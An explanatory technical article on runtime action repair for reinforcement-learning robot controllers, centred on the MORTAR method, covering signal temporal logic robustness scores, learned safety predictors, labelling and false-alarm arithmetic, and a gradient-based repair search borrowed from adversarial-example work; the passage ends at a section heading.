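# Runtime action repair for deep reinforcement learning controllers in cyber-physical systems

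## What is runtime action repair, and what counts as a violation?

Runtime action repair aims to keep a machine within its safety rules while a learned controller steers it. A separate piece of software, the repair layer, sits between the controller and the machine. It estimates whether each command the controller proposes would lead to a violation of the rules and, if so, sends the machine a different command. The repair layer does not change the controller. In *MORTAR*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a repair layer and tested it on five tasks for a simulated robot arm.

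### The control loop

A robot arm is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software senses and steers a physical process. It runs in a loop. At each step $t$, sensors measure the state $s_t$, which might include the angles of the arm's joints and the position of a ball on a tray. The controller $\pi$, also called the policy, turns the state into an action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. Actuators, here the motors in the joints, carry out the action. The physical process moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the sensors measure again. The sequence of states over $T$ steps, $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, is called a trajectory.

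Control engineers traditionally design $\pi$ from control theory, often with a mathematical model of the machine. In deep reinforcement learning, $\pi$ is a neural network trained without being given the correct actions. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores them. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a run. The engineer doesn't have to solve the machine's dynamics, which is a large part of the method's appeal for tasks like catching a thrown ball.

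Two training methods matter for the experiments on MORTAR. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far each update can shift the controller's behaviour. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) achieves a similar restraint with less computation, by clipping the training objective so that a large shift brings no further gain in the objective. The arm tasks come from a public benchmark that Zhou, Song and colleagues developed with industrial partners and described in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2023). They tried five training methods, and only PPO and TRPO produced working controllers, according to the benchmark's results page, *RQ2*. Most of those controllers completed their task in more than 90% of trials.

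### Why a good average does not rule out unsafe actions

Training raises a controller's total reward per run, averaged over many runs. That average can be excellent even when a few runs go badly wrong. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a simple example with a safety cost in place of reward. A controller that incurs no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean cost of 10. It therefore meets a budget of 25 on average, although one run in ten incurs four times that amount.

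They then measured controllers trained with five standard methods that try to limit cost while earning reward, including variants of PPO and TRPO. On three simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so their mean cost would have been enough to reveal the problem. The one controller that fits the example had a mean cost of 19, which was within budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It stayed within budget on average only by earning very little reward.

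Controllers that look nearly perfect also have rare failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ran 100,000 random tests on each of four well-trained controllers and found between 56 and 226 failures per controller. These counts are a poor guide to how often controllers fail in general, because Lin and colleagues kept retraining until each one failed at least once but fewer than 500 times. The cause of the failures is relevant to repair. Lin and colleagues checked that even the hardest starting conditions were solvable, so each failure happened because the controller chose wrong actions when better ones existed.

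Testing may not find such cases in reasonable time. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six controllers for the cart-pole problem, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The reward matches the safety rule exactly, since the controller earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. All six controllers had a near-maximal average return, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. The method can fail to prove a safe controller safe, so a missing proof does not establish a fault, but two of the six did fail in actual runs. One of those two failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A thousand test runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of hitting such a state. These controllers were decision trees, which are easier to verify than neural networks, but the chance of hitting a rare failure in testing is calculated the same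 way for both.

Another problem is that conditions change after training. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a learned driving controller that had appeared highly reliable under its training conditions, typically a single road surface and a single initial state. The 1,152 simulated trials followed a protocol independent of the training set-up. It required the car to complete the manoeuvre and to be recoverable when the controller handed back control, and only 16.9% of the trials were acceptable.

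### Where the repair layer sits

The repair layer goes into the loop after the controller and before the actuators. At each step of MORTAR, the layer reads the state $s_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$ and passes both to a learned predictor, which returns an estimate of how safe the rest of the run will be. If the estimate reaches a preset threshold, the action goes through unchanged. If it falls short, the layer computes a correction $a_t^p$ and sends the machine the repaired action

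$$a_t^r = a_t + a_t^p.$$

The machine moves, the sensors report a new state, and the controller proposes its next action from that state. The controller receives no signal that its previous action was repaired, so the repair affects it only through the new state.

The layer treats the controller as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, never its weights or internal states. Repair is therefore possible even when an operator cannot open the network or may not alter it, as when a supplier delivers the controller sealed. Retraining the controller or editing its weights requires more access. Only the controller is a black box, since the predictor network belongs to the layer and can be fully inspected.

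### Writing the rule down

A layer that corrects unsafe actions needs an exact definition of "unsafe". Wang and colleagues, like many engineers in this field, use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities behave over time. An STL formula combines a condition on a measurement, such as "the ball is within 0.25 m of the tray's centre", with a specification of when that condition must hold. The operator "always", written $\square_{[a,b]}$, means that the condition must hold at every moment between times $a$ and $b$, while "eventually", written $\lozenge_{[a,b]}$, means that it must hold at least once in that interval. Formulas can also use "not", "and" and "until".

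In the benchmark's ball-balancing task the arm holds a tray and has to keep a ball near the middle. The rule reads

$$\square_{[1,5]}\;\bigl(\lVert \text{ball} - \text{tray} \rVert \le 0.25\bigr),$$

so the distance limit applies from time 1 to time 5, and a ball that starts off centre has a moment to settle. The point-reaching task uses "eventually" instead, because the arm's finger has to arrive at its target only once.

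A yes-or-no verdict on a formula is often too coarse. A ball that stayed within 1 cm of the centre and one that came within a hair of the limit both pass, though an engineer would worry about the second. STL therefore has a numerical reading as well, the robustness score, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the margin. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define it from the inside out. For a simple condition of the form $f(x) > 0$, the score at a given moment is the value of $f$. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. For the two time operators,

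$$\rho(\square_I\,\varphi) = \min_{t \in I}\, \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\lozenge_I\,\varphi) = \max_{t \in I}\, \rho(\varphi, t),$$

where $\rho(\varphi, t)$ is the score of the inner condition $\varphi$ at time $t$. (With continuous time the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum, which makes no difference for a finite list of sensor readings.) "Always" takes the worst moment because a single lapse breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the best moment because a single success satisfies it.

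For the ball, the margin at each moment is the limit minus the distance. Suppose that the sensors record distances of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.22 m over the period that the rule covers:

| Distance from centre | Margin, 0.25 m limit | Margin, 0.10 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.18 m | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| 0.22 m | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| **Score under "always"** | **+0.03** | **−0.12** |

The run satisfies the 0.25 m limit with a score of +0.03, so every reading could have been up to 3 cm worse without changing the verdict. Adding a single reading of 0.30 m would lower the whole run's score to −0.05, the margin of that reading, however good the other readings were. With a reward that adds up over time, by contrast, a long stretch of good balancing could outweigh one bad moment. Under "eventually", the original three readings would score +0.15, and adding the 0.30 m reading would not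 change that score.

As the right-hand column shows, what counts as a violation depends on the limit chosen by whoever writes the rule. The same three readings that passed under the looser limit fail by 12 cm under the tighter one. Tightening the limit can also affect similarly successful controllers very differently. In Wang and colleagues' ball-balancing task, the PPO controller succeeded in 98% of runs under the 0.25 m limit but only 21% under the 0.10 m limit, while the TRPO controller went from 100% to 99%.

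Wang and colleagues define the safety requirement of each task as completing the task, so an arm that fails to insert a peg in a hole violates its specification even if it damages nothing. In the original benchmark, Zhou and colleagues recorded both the success rate and a "dangerous behavior rate", the share of time steps at which the arm was close to failing, and wrote separate STL formulas for the latter. A higher success rate on these tasks is therefore evidence that a controller meets its specification more often, but how much safer that makes it in the everyday sense depends on what the formula requires.

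### Why repair has to rest on a prediction

The robustness score is defined for a complete trajectory, but a repair layer has to act before the trajectory ends. In the ball example, after readings of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.22 m, the final score cannot rise above +0.03, because later readings can lower the minimum but not raise it. How far the score could fall depends on where the ball could still roll. If the ball can never be more than 0.40 m from the centre, the final score lies between −0.15 and +0.03. Deshmukh and colleagues call this range the robust satisfaction interval and give an algorithm that narrows it as each new reading comes in.

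As long as the range includes both positive and negative scores, a conventional runtime monitor, as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) defines it, returns the verdict "unknown". This is a problem for an "always" rule because the monitor can confirm a violation only once the ball has crossed the limit (or, if the monitor also has a model of the physics, once nothing could stop the ball from crossing it). By then it may be too late for a repair to help.

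So the layer has to estimate from the present state whether the system will satisfy its requirement, early enough to intervene. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022) call this general task predictive monitoring in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*. They predict the score rather than just the verdict, partly because the score's size can guide the response. A high predicted score calls for little or no intervention, and a low one calls for a larger correction.

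The final score is hard to predict for three reasons. Most physical processes involve chance, so the same state can lead to many different scores, which the predictor must summarise in a single number. The score also depends on the actions the controller will choose later, so a prediction made for one controller may be wrong for another. Finally, the current state may omit relevant information. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, stress that robustness scores depend on the history of a run. A ball now resting at the centre of the tray may have strayed to 0.30 m a second ago, in which case the run has already failed, but this cannot be detected from the ball's current position and speed. Deshmukh and colleagues write that a predictor's estimate of the score "cannot be formally trusted" while the data are incomplete.

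### What every repair layer has to decide

The designer of a repair layer that relies on imperfect predictions must decide when the layer should intervene, what action it should substitute for the controller's, and how long it may take.

The layer usually intervenes when the predicted score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is high, the layer alters many actions that would have turned out fine, and each needless change could spoil a run that was going well. A low threshold lets more harmful actions through.

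The replacement action has to improve safety while still allowing the system to complete its task. Wang and colleagues avoid searching for the action with the highest predicted score, since extreme caution can leave the task unfinished. They also limit how much a correction can change the action, because large, sudden changes can make a machine unstable or cause it to oscillate.

Wang and colleagues take 60 Hz as a typical rate for a controller of this kind, which allows 16.67 milliseconds for each pass through the loop. The controller's own computation, the prediction and any repair must all fit into that period, or the command reaches the motors late, after the ball has moved.

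## How can a learned model judge an action before it is carried out?

MORTAR's predictor, $M(s, a)$, is a small neural network that estimates the run's final robustness score from the measured state and the proposed action. Before the machine goes into service, Wang and colleagues train the predictor on recordings of the controller at work. Each combination of task and controller needs its own predictor, so five tasks with two controllers each required ten.

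### From recorded runs to a predictor

The recordings have to include plenty of failures, but a well-trained controller produces few. The PPO controller for ball balancing, for instance, fails in about 2% of runs. Wang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the controller's actions while they record. The noisy controllers' listed success rates range from 43% to 79%, compared with 82% to 100% without noise. The TRPO controller for ball catching, for example, fell from 97% to 54%.

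The noise also lets the recordings capture the effects of different actions in the same state, which a predictor needs to tell a good action from a bad one. Without noise, the controller always chooses the same action in a given state.

For each task and controller, Wang and colleagues record 5,000 runs of 300 steps, which gives 1.5 million state-action pairs. After each run, they compute its robustness score and assign it to all 300 pairs. Suppose noise knocks the ball 0.40 m off centre near the end of a run with a 0.25 m limit. Every pair in that run scores −0.15, including those from the early steps when the ball sat still in the middle of the tray. Wang and colleagues justify the shared label by the strong correlation between the steps of a run.

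The network then learns to predict the label from the pair. In operation, the layer flags an action as unsafe if

$$M(s_t, a_t) < \psi_{\text{thres}},$$

where $\psi_{\text{thres}}$ is the threshold. Wang and colleagues set it to 0, the boundary between satisfying the rule and breaking it. Because the output is a graded score and not just a verdict, the layer can also compute which small changes to the action would raise it.

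### How good the predictions are

Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of the recorded data for testing. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the predictor put on the correct side of zero. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen safe pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

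| Task | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, TRPO | AUC, PPO | AUC, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cube stacking | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Peg in hole | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Ball balancing | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Ball catching | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The F1-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases caught, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

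These results are good, but how good depends on the proportion of runs that failed. The noisy PPO controller for ball balancing succeeded 79% of the time, so a predictor that called every action safe would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained predictor. The gain was much larger for the peg task, where the noisy PPO controller failed in 57% of runs. Calling every action unsafe would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 87% for the trained predictor.

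Wang and colleagues give the proportions of their data split but don't say whether they divided the data by run or by pair. If pairs from the same run went into both the training and test sets, the network could have scored well partly by recognising the run, since all pairs from a run have the same label.

The mean squared errors, between 0.025 and 0.234, are harder to interpret. If the scores are in metres, as the formulas suggest, the error of 0.176 for PPO ball balancing corresponds to a root mean squared error of 0.42 m, which is larger than the maximum possible score of 0.25 m. A few runs in which the ball flew far off the tray could account for much of this, because squaring gives large errors most of the weight. Even so, a predictor can be right about whether a run's score is above or below zero without accurately predicting how far it is from zero.

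None of these figures shows that the output depends much on the action. The state alone may reveal most of the outcome. For example, a ball already rolling off the tray will probably fall whatever the arm does next. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on a predictor that estimates risk from camera images and a robot's proposed movements, by replacing those movements with ones from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged, fell from 76% to 67%, so the predictor was using the action. However, a companion model given only the images reached 74%. A high test score is therefore possible with almost no information about the action, which is the only thing a repair layer can change. The same swap would be an easy way to test whether $M$ uses the action.

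### What the shared label teaches

In the run where the ball strayed near the end, the network is trained on hundreds of sensible actions in safe states paired with a failing score. Conversely, a risky action gets a passing score if the controller recovers from it. An "always" rule also counts past violations, so once the ball has crossed the limit, every later action in that run gets a failing label, however well it brings the ball back.

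Averaging reduces the effect of the wrong labels. If training minimises squared error, as is usual for a numerical label, the output for a pair approaches the average label of similar pairs. The calm opening of a run looks much the same in good and bad runs, so its predicted score ends up near the average for the whole dataset. A ball at 0.24 m and rolling outward appears mostly in failed runs and gets a low score. The wrong labels therefore pull predictions towards the average more than they reverse them. However, if more than half of the noisy runs failed, the dataset average may be below zero, and the layer would then flag ordinary opening moves. The 1.5 million pairs also contain only 5,000 independent scores, which limits how much averaging can help.

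The best measurements of how often shared labels are wrong come from work on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most of these controllers learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, and the detectors built for them usually raise an alarm without correcting anything, but the labelling problem is the same. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that in failed runs of one such controller, OpenVLA, the failure began on average 40% of the way through, so labelling every step "failed" mislabels about two-fifths of them.

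Their alternative requires the riskiest step of a failed run to score higher than the riskiest step of a successful one, without specifying which step was at fault. It also pushes the scores after the sharpest rise above those before it. This raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over copying the label, for both controllers tested. However, their detector uses the controller's internal states, so it would not work with a sealed controller. Its labels were also plain successes and failures, whereas MORTAR's are graded scores. The gain may therefore not be the same size for MORTAR.

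A simpler fix is to let the label rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. When Liu and colleagues did this with their image-only model, balanced accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, and the average alarm in a failed run came 45% of the way through instead of 95% (counting a missed failure as 100%). With another detector, the same change moved the average alarm from 93% to 64% of the way through but reduced balanced accuracy from 80% to 69%. A repair layer needs early alarms because it has to act while the run can still be saved.

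Other researchers add some information about when a run went wrong. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) worked with a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches. A person marks only the stage at which a failed run went wrong. The label follows the same rising curve as in a successful run up to that stage, then decays. Of the five label shapes they compared, this was the easiest for the network to fit, but it produced the smallest gap between the average scores of successful and failed runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) starts from labels for whole runs and refines the detector with labels for selected moments. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) automates the labelling by having a general-purpose AI model watch each video and identify the frame at which the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent.

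Signal temporal logic makes part of that work unnecessary, because computing the score of an "always" rule also shows when the worst moment occurred. A designer could label each pair with the score of only the rest of the run, so that an early lapse would not count against later actions. These labels would still not identify the action at fault, since the mistake comes some time before the ball crosses the limit.

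The designer can get a cleaner label if the simulator can start from any chosen state. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes how to do this for systems with randomness. The method samples a state, simulates many futures from it, and scores each one. This gives a distribution of scores for that state, unaffected by anything that happened earlier. To judge an action as well, the simulation would start with that action, and the controller would then take over. The drawback is that this method needs many more simulations. At 50 futures per state, 5,000 simulated runs would label only 100 states, while MORTAR's method labels 1.5 million pairs with the same number of runs.

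### One predictor for several controllers

Wang and colleagues describe the predictor's dependence on one task and one controller as a major limitation. Even for the same task, a new controller requires new recordings and a new predictor, because the controller's later actions affect the final score. For example, whether a ball at 0.20 m is safe may depend on how reliably the controller brings it back. Noise causes a smaller version of this problem, because the training scores come from runs in which it continued to the end. $M$ is therefore likely to predict worse outcomes than the same controller would achieve without noise.

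Wang and colleagues suggest building a predictor that relies only on the characteristics of the machine. Liu and colleagues have recently done this in part. Their monitor estimates what the scene will look like after the next few movements, then rates the risk of that scene. A push moves an object the same way whichever controller proposed it, so the scene estimate should carry over to other controllers. A monitor trained on runs of OpenVLA had a balanced accuracy of 82% on another controller, π0, compared with 87% for a monitor trained on π0 itself. A monitor trained on π0 had a balanced accuracy of 68% on OpenVLA, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA.

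A failure detector trained on one controller can also fail almost completely on another. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on observations and proposed actions alone. On a real robot arm, a detector trained on the controller π0.5 reached an AUC of 0.94 on runs of another controller, ACT, as good as one trained on ACT. A detector trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5, close to guessing, compared with 0.87 for one trained on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes that ACT does not. A detector trained only on ACT may then treat the start of a recovery as a failure. This error would be especially unhelpful in a repair layer, which would interrupt the controller just as it was correcting itself.

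New tasks are harder still. When Liu and colleagues trained on seven tasks and tested on three others, balanced accuracy was 68%, even though they had adjusted the alarm thresholds using runs of the new tasks. A shared predictor may reduce the recording needed for each new controller, but the evidence doesn't yet support using one without testing it on the specific controller and task.

### What "black-box" still requires

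MORTAR does not need access to the inside of the controller's network, but it does need to run the controller with noise added to its commands, which makes many runs fail. At 60 Hz, a run of 300 steps lasts 5 seconds, so 5,000 runs take about 7 hours, not counting the time to reset the arm and the objects. This is practical in a simulator. On a real machine, a noisy controller that succeeds 43% of the time would fail about 2,850 times, which might be acceptable for an arm that misses a hole with a peg, but not for a car. An operator who cannot inspect the controller's network therefore needs access to its commands, so that noise can be added, and either a good simulator or a machine on which failure does little harm.

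Less reliable controllers produce failures to train on without added noise. Liu and colleagues trained monitors for three real-robot tasks on 40 to 200 runs each, using controllers that failed in 25% to 50% of attempts. Labels can also come from human supervision. Sa and colleagues labelled the moments when an operator took over from the sandwich robot, and started each label 1.5 seconds earlier to allow for reaction time. Adding these labels to hand-made ones raised the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%. The test used the operator's interventions as the standard, so it measured agreement with a person's judgement more than failure itself. The approach also required someone to watch the robot.

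### Why most alarms can be false

Noise makes failures common enough to learn from, but it also makes them far more common in the test data than they will be in use. This changes what an alarm means. Suppose that a predictor catches 90% of bad cases and passes 90% of good ones. (These two figures are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple.) A case is one state-action pair, and it is bad if its run ends in failure, as in MORTAR's labels. Since all runs have the same length, the share of bad cases equals the share of failed runs. For two of the PPO controllers, 1,000 cases would work out as follows:

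| Controller | Bad cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball balancing, with noise | 210 | 189 | 79 | 71% |
| Ball balancing, in use | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Peg in hole, with noise | 570 | 513 | 43 | 92% |
| Peg in hole, in use | 180 | 162 | 82 | 66% |

The predictor is equally good in all four rows, which differ only in failure rate. For ball balancing, it would look respectable on the noisy test data, but in use about five out of six alarms would be false. Some of the alarms counted as correct would also be for harmless actions taken early in a run that later failed.

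Measured error rates lead to the same conclusion. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the controller failed in half of its runs, and their monitor caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes. If the controller failed in only 2% of runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of the runs with an alarm would be failures.

Each false alarm makes a repair layer change an action needlessly. At the assumed rates, a successful run of 300 steps would contain 30 false alarms on average. The layer helps overall only if its needed repairs do more good than its needless ones do harm. In the ball-balancing example, with 98 needless repairs for every 18 needed ones, a needless repair must do less than about a fifth as much harm as a needed one does good. In the peg task, with 82 needless repairs for every 162 needed ones, a needless repair could do almost twice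 as much harm as a needed one does good before the layer became counterproductive.

The reliable controller also has more successful runs that repair could turn into failures. If repair fixed both failing runs in every hundred but made two of the 98 successful ones fail, the success rate would not change.

### Choosing the threshold

When a controller rarely fails, this arithmetic supports a lower threshold, and so fewer repairs, than the noisy test data would suggest, unless a missed failure is very harmful. For half of the alarms in the ball-balancing example to be real, the predictor would have to pass about 98% of good cases while still catching 90% of bad ones. MORTAR defines the threshold as zero or above, so a designer who wanted fewer repairs than a threshold of zero produces would have to depart from that definition.

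A designer can also require two warning signals before the layer acts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its proposed actions are unusually uncertain. This produced far fewer false alarms than accepting either signal alone, and the method still predicted 91% of failures. Where a failure could injure someone, the same work recommends accepting either signal. Liu and colleagues also preferred accepting either signal, because it caught more failures sooner. Requiring both of their signals in the test described above reduced false alarms from 21 to 6, but it also reduced the number of failures caught from 62 to 41.

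Whether an action passes a threshold on its predicted score depends on how badly runs fail as well as how often, so the threshold does not limit the probability of failure. Suppose an action scores +0.15 in 90% of runs and −0.20 in the other 10%. The average is +0.115, so a predictor that had learned this average perfectly would pass the action at a threshold of 0, despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. If the same 10% of runs scored −2 instead, the average would be −0.065 and the layer would intervene.

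The right threshold also depends on the rule under which the predictor was trained. Wang and colleagues trained all their predictors under the looser, standard rules and also tested repair under stricter ones. For ball balancing, tightening the limit from 0.25 m to 0.10 m lowers every run's score by 0.15, so a predictor trained under the looser limit needs a threshold of 0.15 to enforce the stricter one. At a threshold of 0, even a perfect predictor would pass an action that let the ball roll 0.20 m from the centre. The PPO controller succeeds in 98% of runs under the looser limit and 21% under the stricter one, so in every hundred runs, such a predictor would fail to flag 77 of the 79 that break the stricter limit.

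## How does the repair layer compute a replacement action?

When the predicted score of a proposed action falls below the threshold, MORTAR's repair layer has a few milliseconds to find a replacement. It adjusts the proposed action, using the predictor to work out which adjustments raise the score. It does not run the controller again, because the controller returns the same action for the same state. Wang and colleagues define the ideal adjustment as the solution to an optimisation problem and use a fast procedure to approximate it.

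### The optimisation problem

The layer adds a correction, or patch, $a_t^p$ to the controller's action. The ideal patch solves

$$\min_{a_t^p}\ \bigl(M(s_t, a_t + a_t^p) - \psi_{\max}\bigr)^2$$

subject to

$$\psi_{\text{thres}} \le M(s_t, a_t + a_t^p) \le \psi_{\max}, \qquad A_{\min} \le a_t + a_t^p \le A_{\max}.$$

The state $s_t$ stays fixed. The objective in the first line is to bring the predicted score as close as possible to a target, $\psi_{\max}$. The constraints require the new action's predicted score to pass the threshold that the old action failed, without exceeding the target, and the new action itself to stay within a permitted range.

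The target comes from the recorded runs used to train the predictor:

$$\psi_{\max} = \bar\psi + 2\sigma_\psi,$$

where $\bar\psi$ is the mean of their robustness scores and $\sigma_\psi$ the standard deviation.

The action bounds come from the same recordings:

$$A_{\min} = \max(\bar A - 2\sigma_A,\ a_{\min}), \qquad A_{\max} = \min(\bar A + 2\sigma_A,\ a_{\max}).$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the recorded actions, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of them. Suppose the actions have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and range from −0.4 to 1.0. Two standard deviations below the mean is −0.5, which is lower than any recorded action, so the lower bound is −0.4. The upper bound is 0.7, two standard deviations above the mean, although a few recorded actions are higher.

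Wang and colleagues use these bounds to keep repaired actions valid and to avoid outliers. The bounds also keep the search near actions for which the predictor had plenty of training data. However, they rule out rare, extreme actions that may be needed in an emergency. They are also the same in every state, so an action within them can still be unlike any recorded in the current state.

### Why the target is not the highest score

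The target is meant partly to prevent the system from being so cautious that it leaves the task unfinished. For example, if a rule requires a robot arm to keep its distance from a person, the score rises as the arm moves away. The highest-scoring action is then always to retreat, and the arm never picks up the cube it was meant to stack. The upper limit also excludes unreasonably high predictions, because a predicted score far above any in the recordings is more likely to be an error than a sign of an exceptional action.

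The first reason matters less in the five tasks on which Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR, because the safety rule in each is to complete the task. In ball balancing, the score is higher when the ball is closer to the centre of the tray, which is also what the task requires.

How much the target limits the search depends on how the recorded scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, only about 2% of runs score above the mean plus two standard deviations, so the target is high but attainable. The scores in these tasks probably don't follow a bell curve, because each rule limits a distance, so no run can score more than the limit, whereas a failed run can score far below zero. For example, if 79% of the noisy ball-balancing runs scored +0.15 and the other 21% scored −0.85, the mean would be −0.06 and the standard deviation 0.41. The target would then be 0.75, well above the highest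 possible score of 0.25. When no run can reach the target, the optimisation problem amounts to finding the highest-scoring action.

The real spread for the PPO controller was probably at least this wide. If the scores are in metres, the predictor's root mean squared error was 0.42 m, and the standard deviation was larger than that if the predictor did better than always guessing the mean.

### A method from adversarial examples

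Solving the problem exactly could take many evaluations of the predictor, which Wang and colleagues regard as the main computational burden. MORTAR instead uses the basic iterative method (BIM), which tends to need fewer evaluations than general-purpose solvers such as Nelder-Mead and COBYLA. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced BIM in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) as a way to fool image classifiers.

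An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. For example, a photograph of a washing machine can be altered so that a classifier no longer recognises it, even though a person sees no difference. To find such a change, an attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, and how quickly. An earlier "fast" method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error.

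BIM takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\bigl\{X_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{\text{true}}))\bigr\}.$$

$J$ is the error on the correct label $y_{\text{true}}$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 brightness level out of 255 per step, and took 20 steps for $\epsilon = 16$. On 50,000 images, BIM produced better adversarial images than the single-step method when $\epsilon$ was below 48. They also described a targeted version, which steers the network towards a chosen label rather than just away from the correct one. None of these methods is guaranteed to succeed.

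The same search can repair actions if the predictor replaces the classifier and the action replaces the image. MORTAR uses a targeted version to move the predictor's output towards $\psi_{\max}$. An image attack succeeds by making the network wrong, because altering a few pixels doesn't change what a photograph shows. Repair differs because changing a robot's action changes what happens next, so the higher score can be correct. However, the gradient can also lead to an unsafe action that the predictor scores as safe.

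Wang and colleagues do not write out their update rule, but the standard form follows from the objective. Its gradient with respect to the action is

$$\nabla_a (M - \psi_{\max})^2 = 2\,(M - \psi_{\max})\,\nabla_a M.$$

As long as the score is below the target, the factor in brackets is negative, so reducing the objective means moving in the direction that raises $M$. Keeping only the sign, as BIM does, gives

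$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1\,\text{sign}(\nabla_a M(s_t, a)).$$

Below the target $\psi_{\max}$, the steps are the same whether the target is 0.3 or 0.75. Its value matters only if a step overshoots it.

The repair layer computes $\nabla_a M$ by backpropagation through the predictor, not through the controller. Backpropagation normally computes the gradients for training a network's weights, but during repair the weights stay fixed and only the action changes.

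### The algorithm step by step

With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, a repair proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the controller's action, compute the gradient of $M$ with respect to the action.
2. Move each component of the action by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score.
3. Score the result. If it lies between $\psi_{\text{thres}}$ and $\psi_{\max}$, stop. Otherwise, repeat from the first step, up to a maximum of three moves.
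4. Take the total change, $a_{\text{adv}}$, and multiply it by a factor $\alpha$ to get the patch, $a_t^p = \alpha\, a_{\text{adv}}$.
5. Add the patch to the controller's action.
6. Clip the result, replacing any value outside $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ with the nearest bound.

The machine then carries out the clipped action. (The symbols are easy to confuse. In Kurakin and colleagues' formula, $\alpha$ is the step and $\epsilon$ limits the total change, whereas in MORTAR $\epsilon$ is the step of 0.1 and $\alpha$ scales the finished patch.)

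In step 3, the search stops once it finds an acceptable action instead of continuing to look for the best one. This saves time and keeps the change smaller.

A robot arm's action has one component per joint, and under the sign rule every joint with a non-zero gradient moves by the full 0.1, so a joint that barely affects the score moves as far as the one that matters most. The rule is better suited to images, where the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately and changing every pixel by the full amount has the greatest effect.

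The published algorithm does not handle a failed search separately. If no action passes after three moves, the layer still scales, clips and sends the action it has reached. The threshold is a hard constraint in the optimisation problem, but the layer does not guarantee that the action it sends will meet it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that the action is a single number and that, in the current state, the predictor's score is

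$$M(a) = 0.4 - 2(a - 0.6)^2.$$

The score peaks at 0.4, when the action is 0.6. The controller proposes an action of 0, and the threshold is 0. The gradient is $-4(a - 0.6)$, which is positive for any action below 0.6, so each move adds 0.1 to the action.

| Moves made | Action | Gradient | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | +0.08 |

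The second move brings the score above the threshold, so the search stops with a change of 0.2. (This assumes that the target is above 0.08.)

Three moves are not always enough. The score is zero at an action of about 0.15, and the search can add at most 0.3, so it cannot repair any proposal below about −0.15. If the controller proposed −0.4, with a score of −1.6, three moves would raise the action to −0.1 and the score to −0.58, but the predictor would still classify the action as unsafe.

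### The executed action may not pass the check

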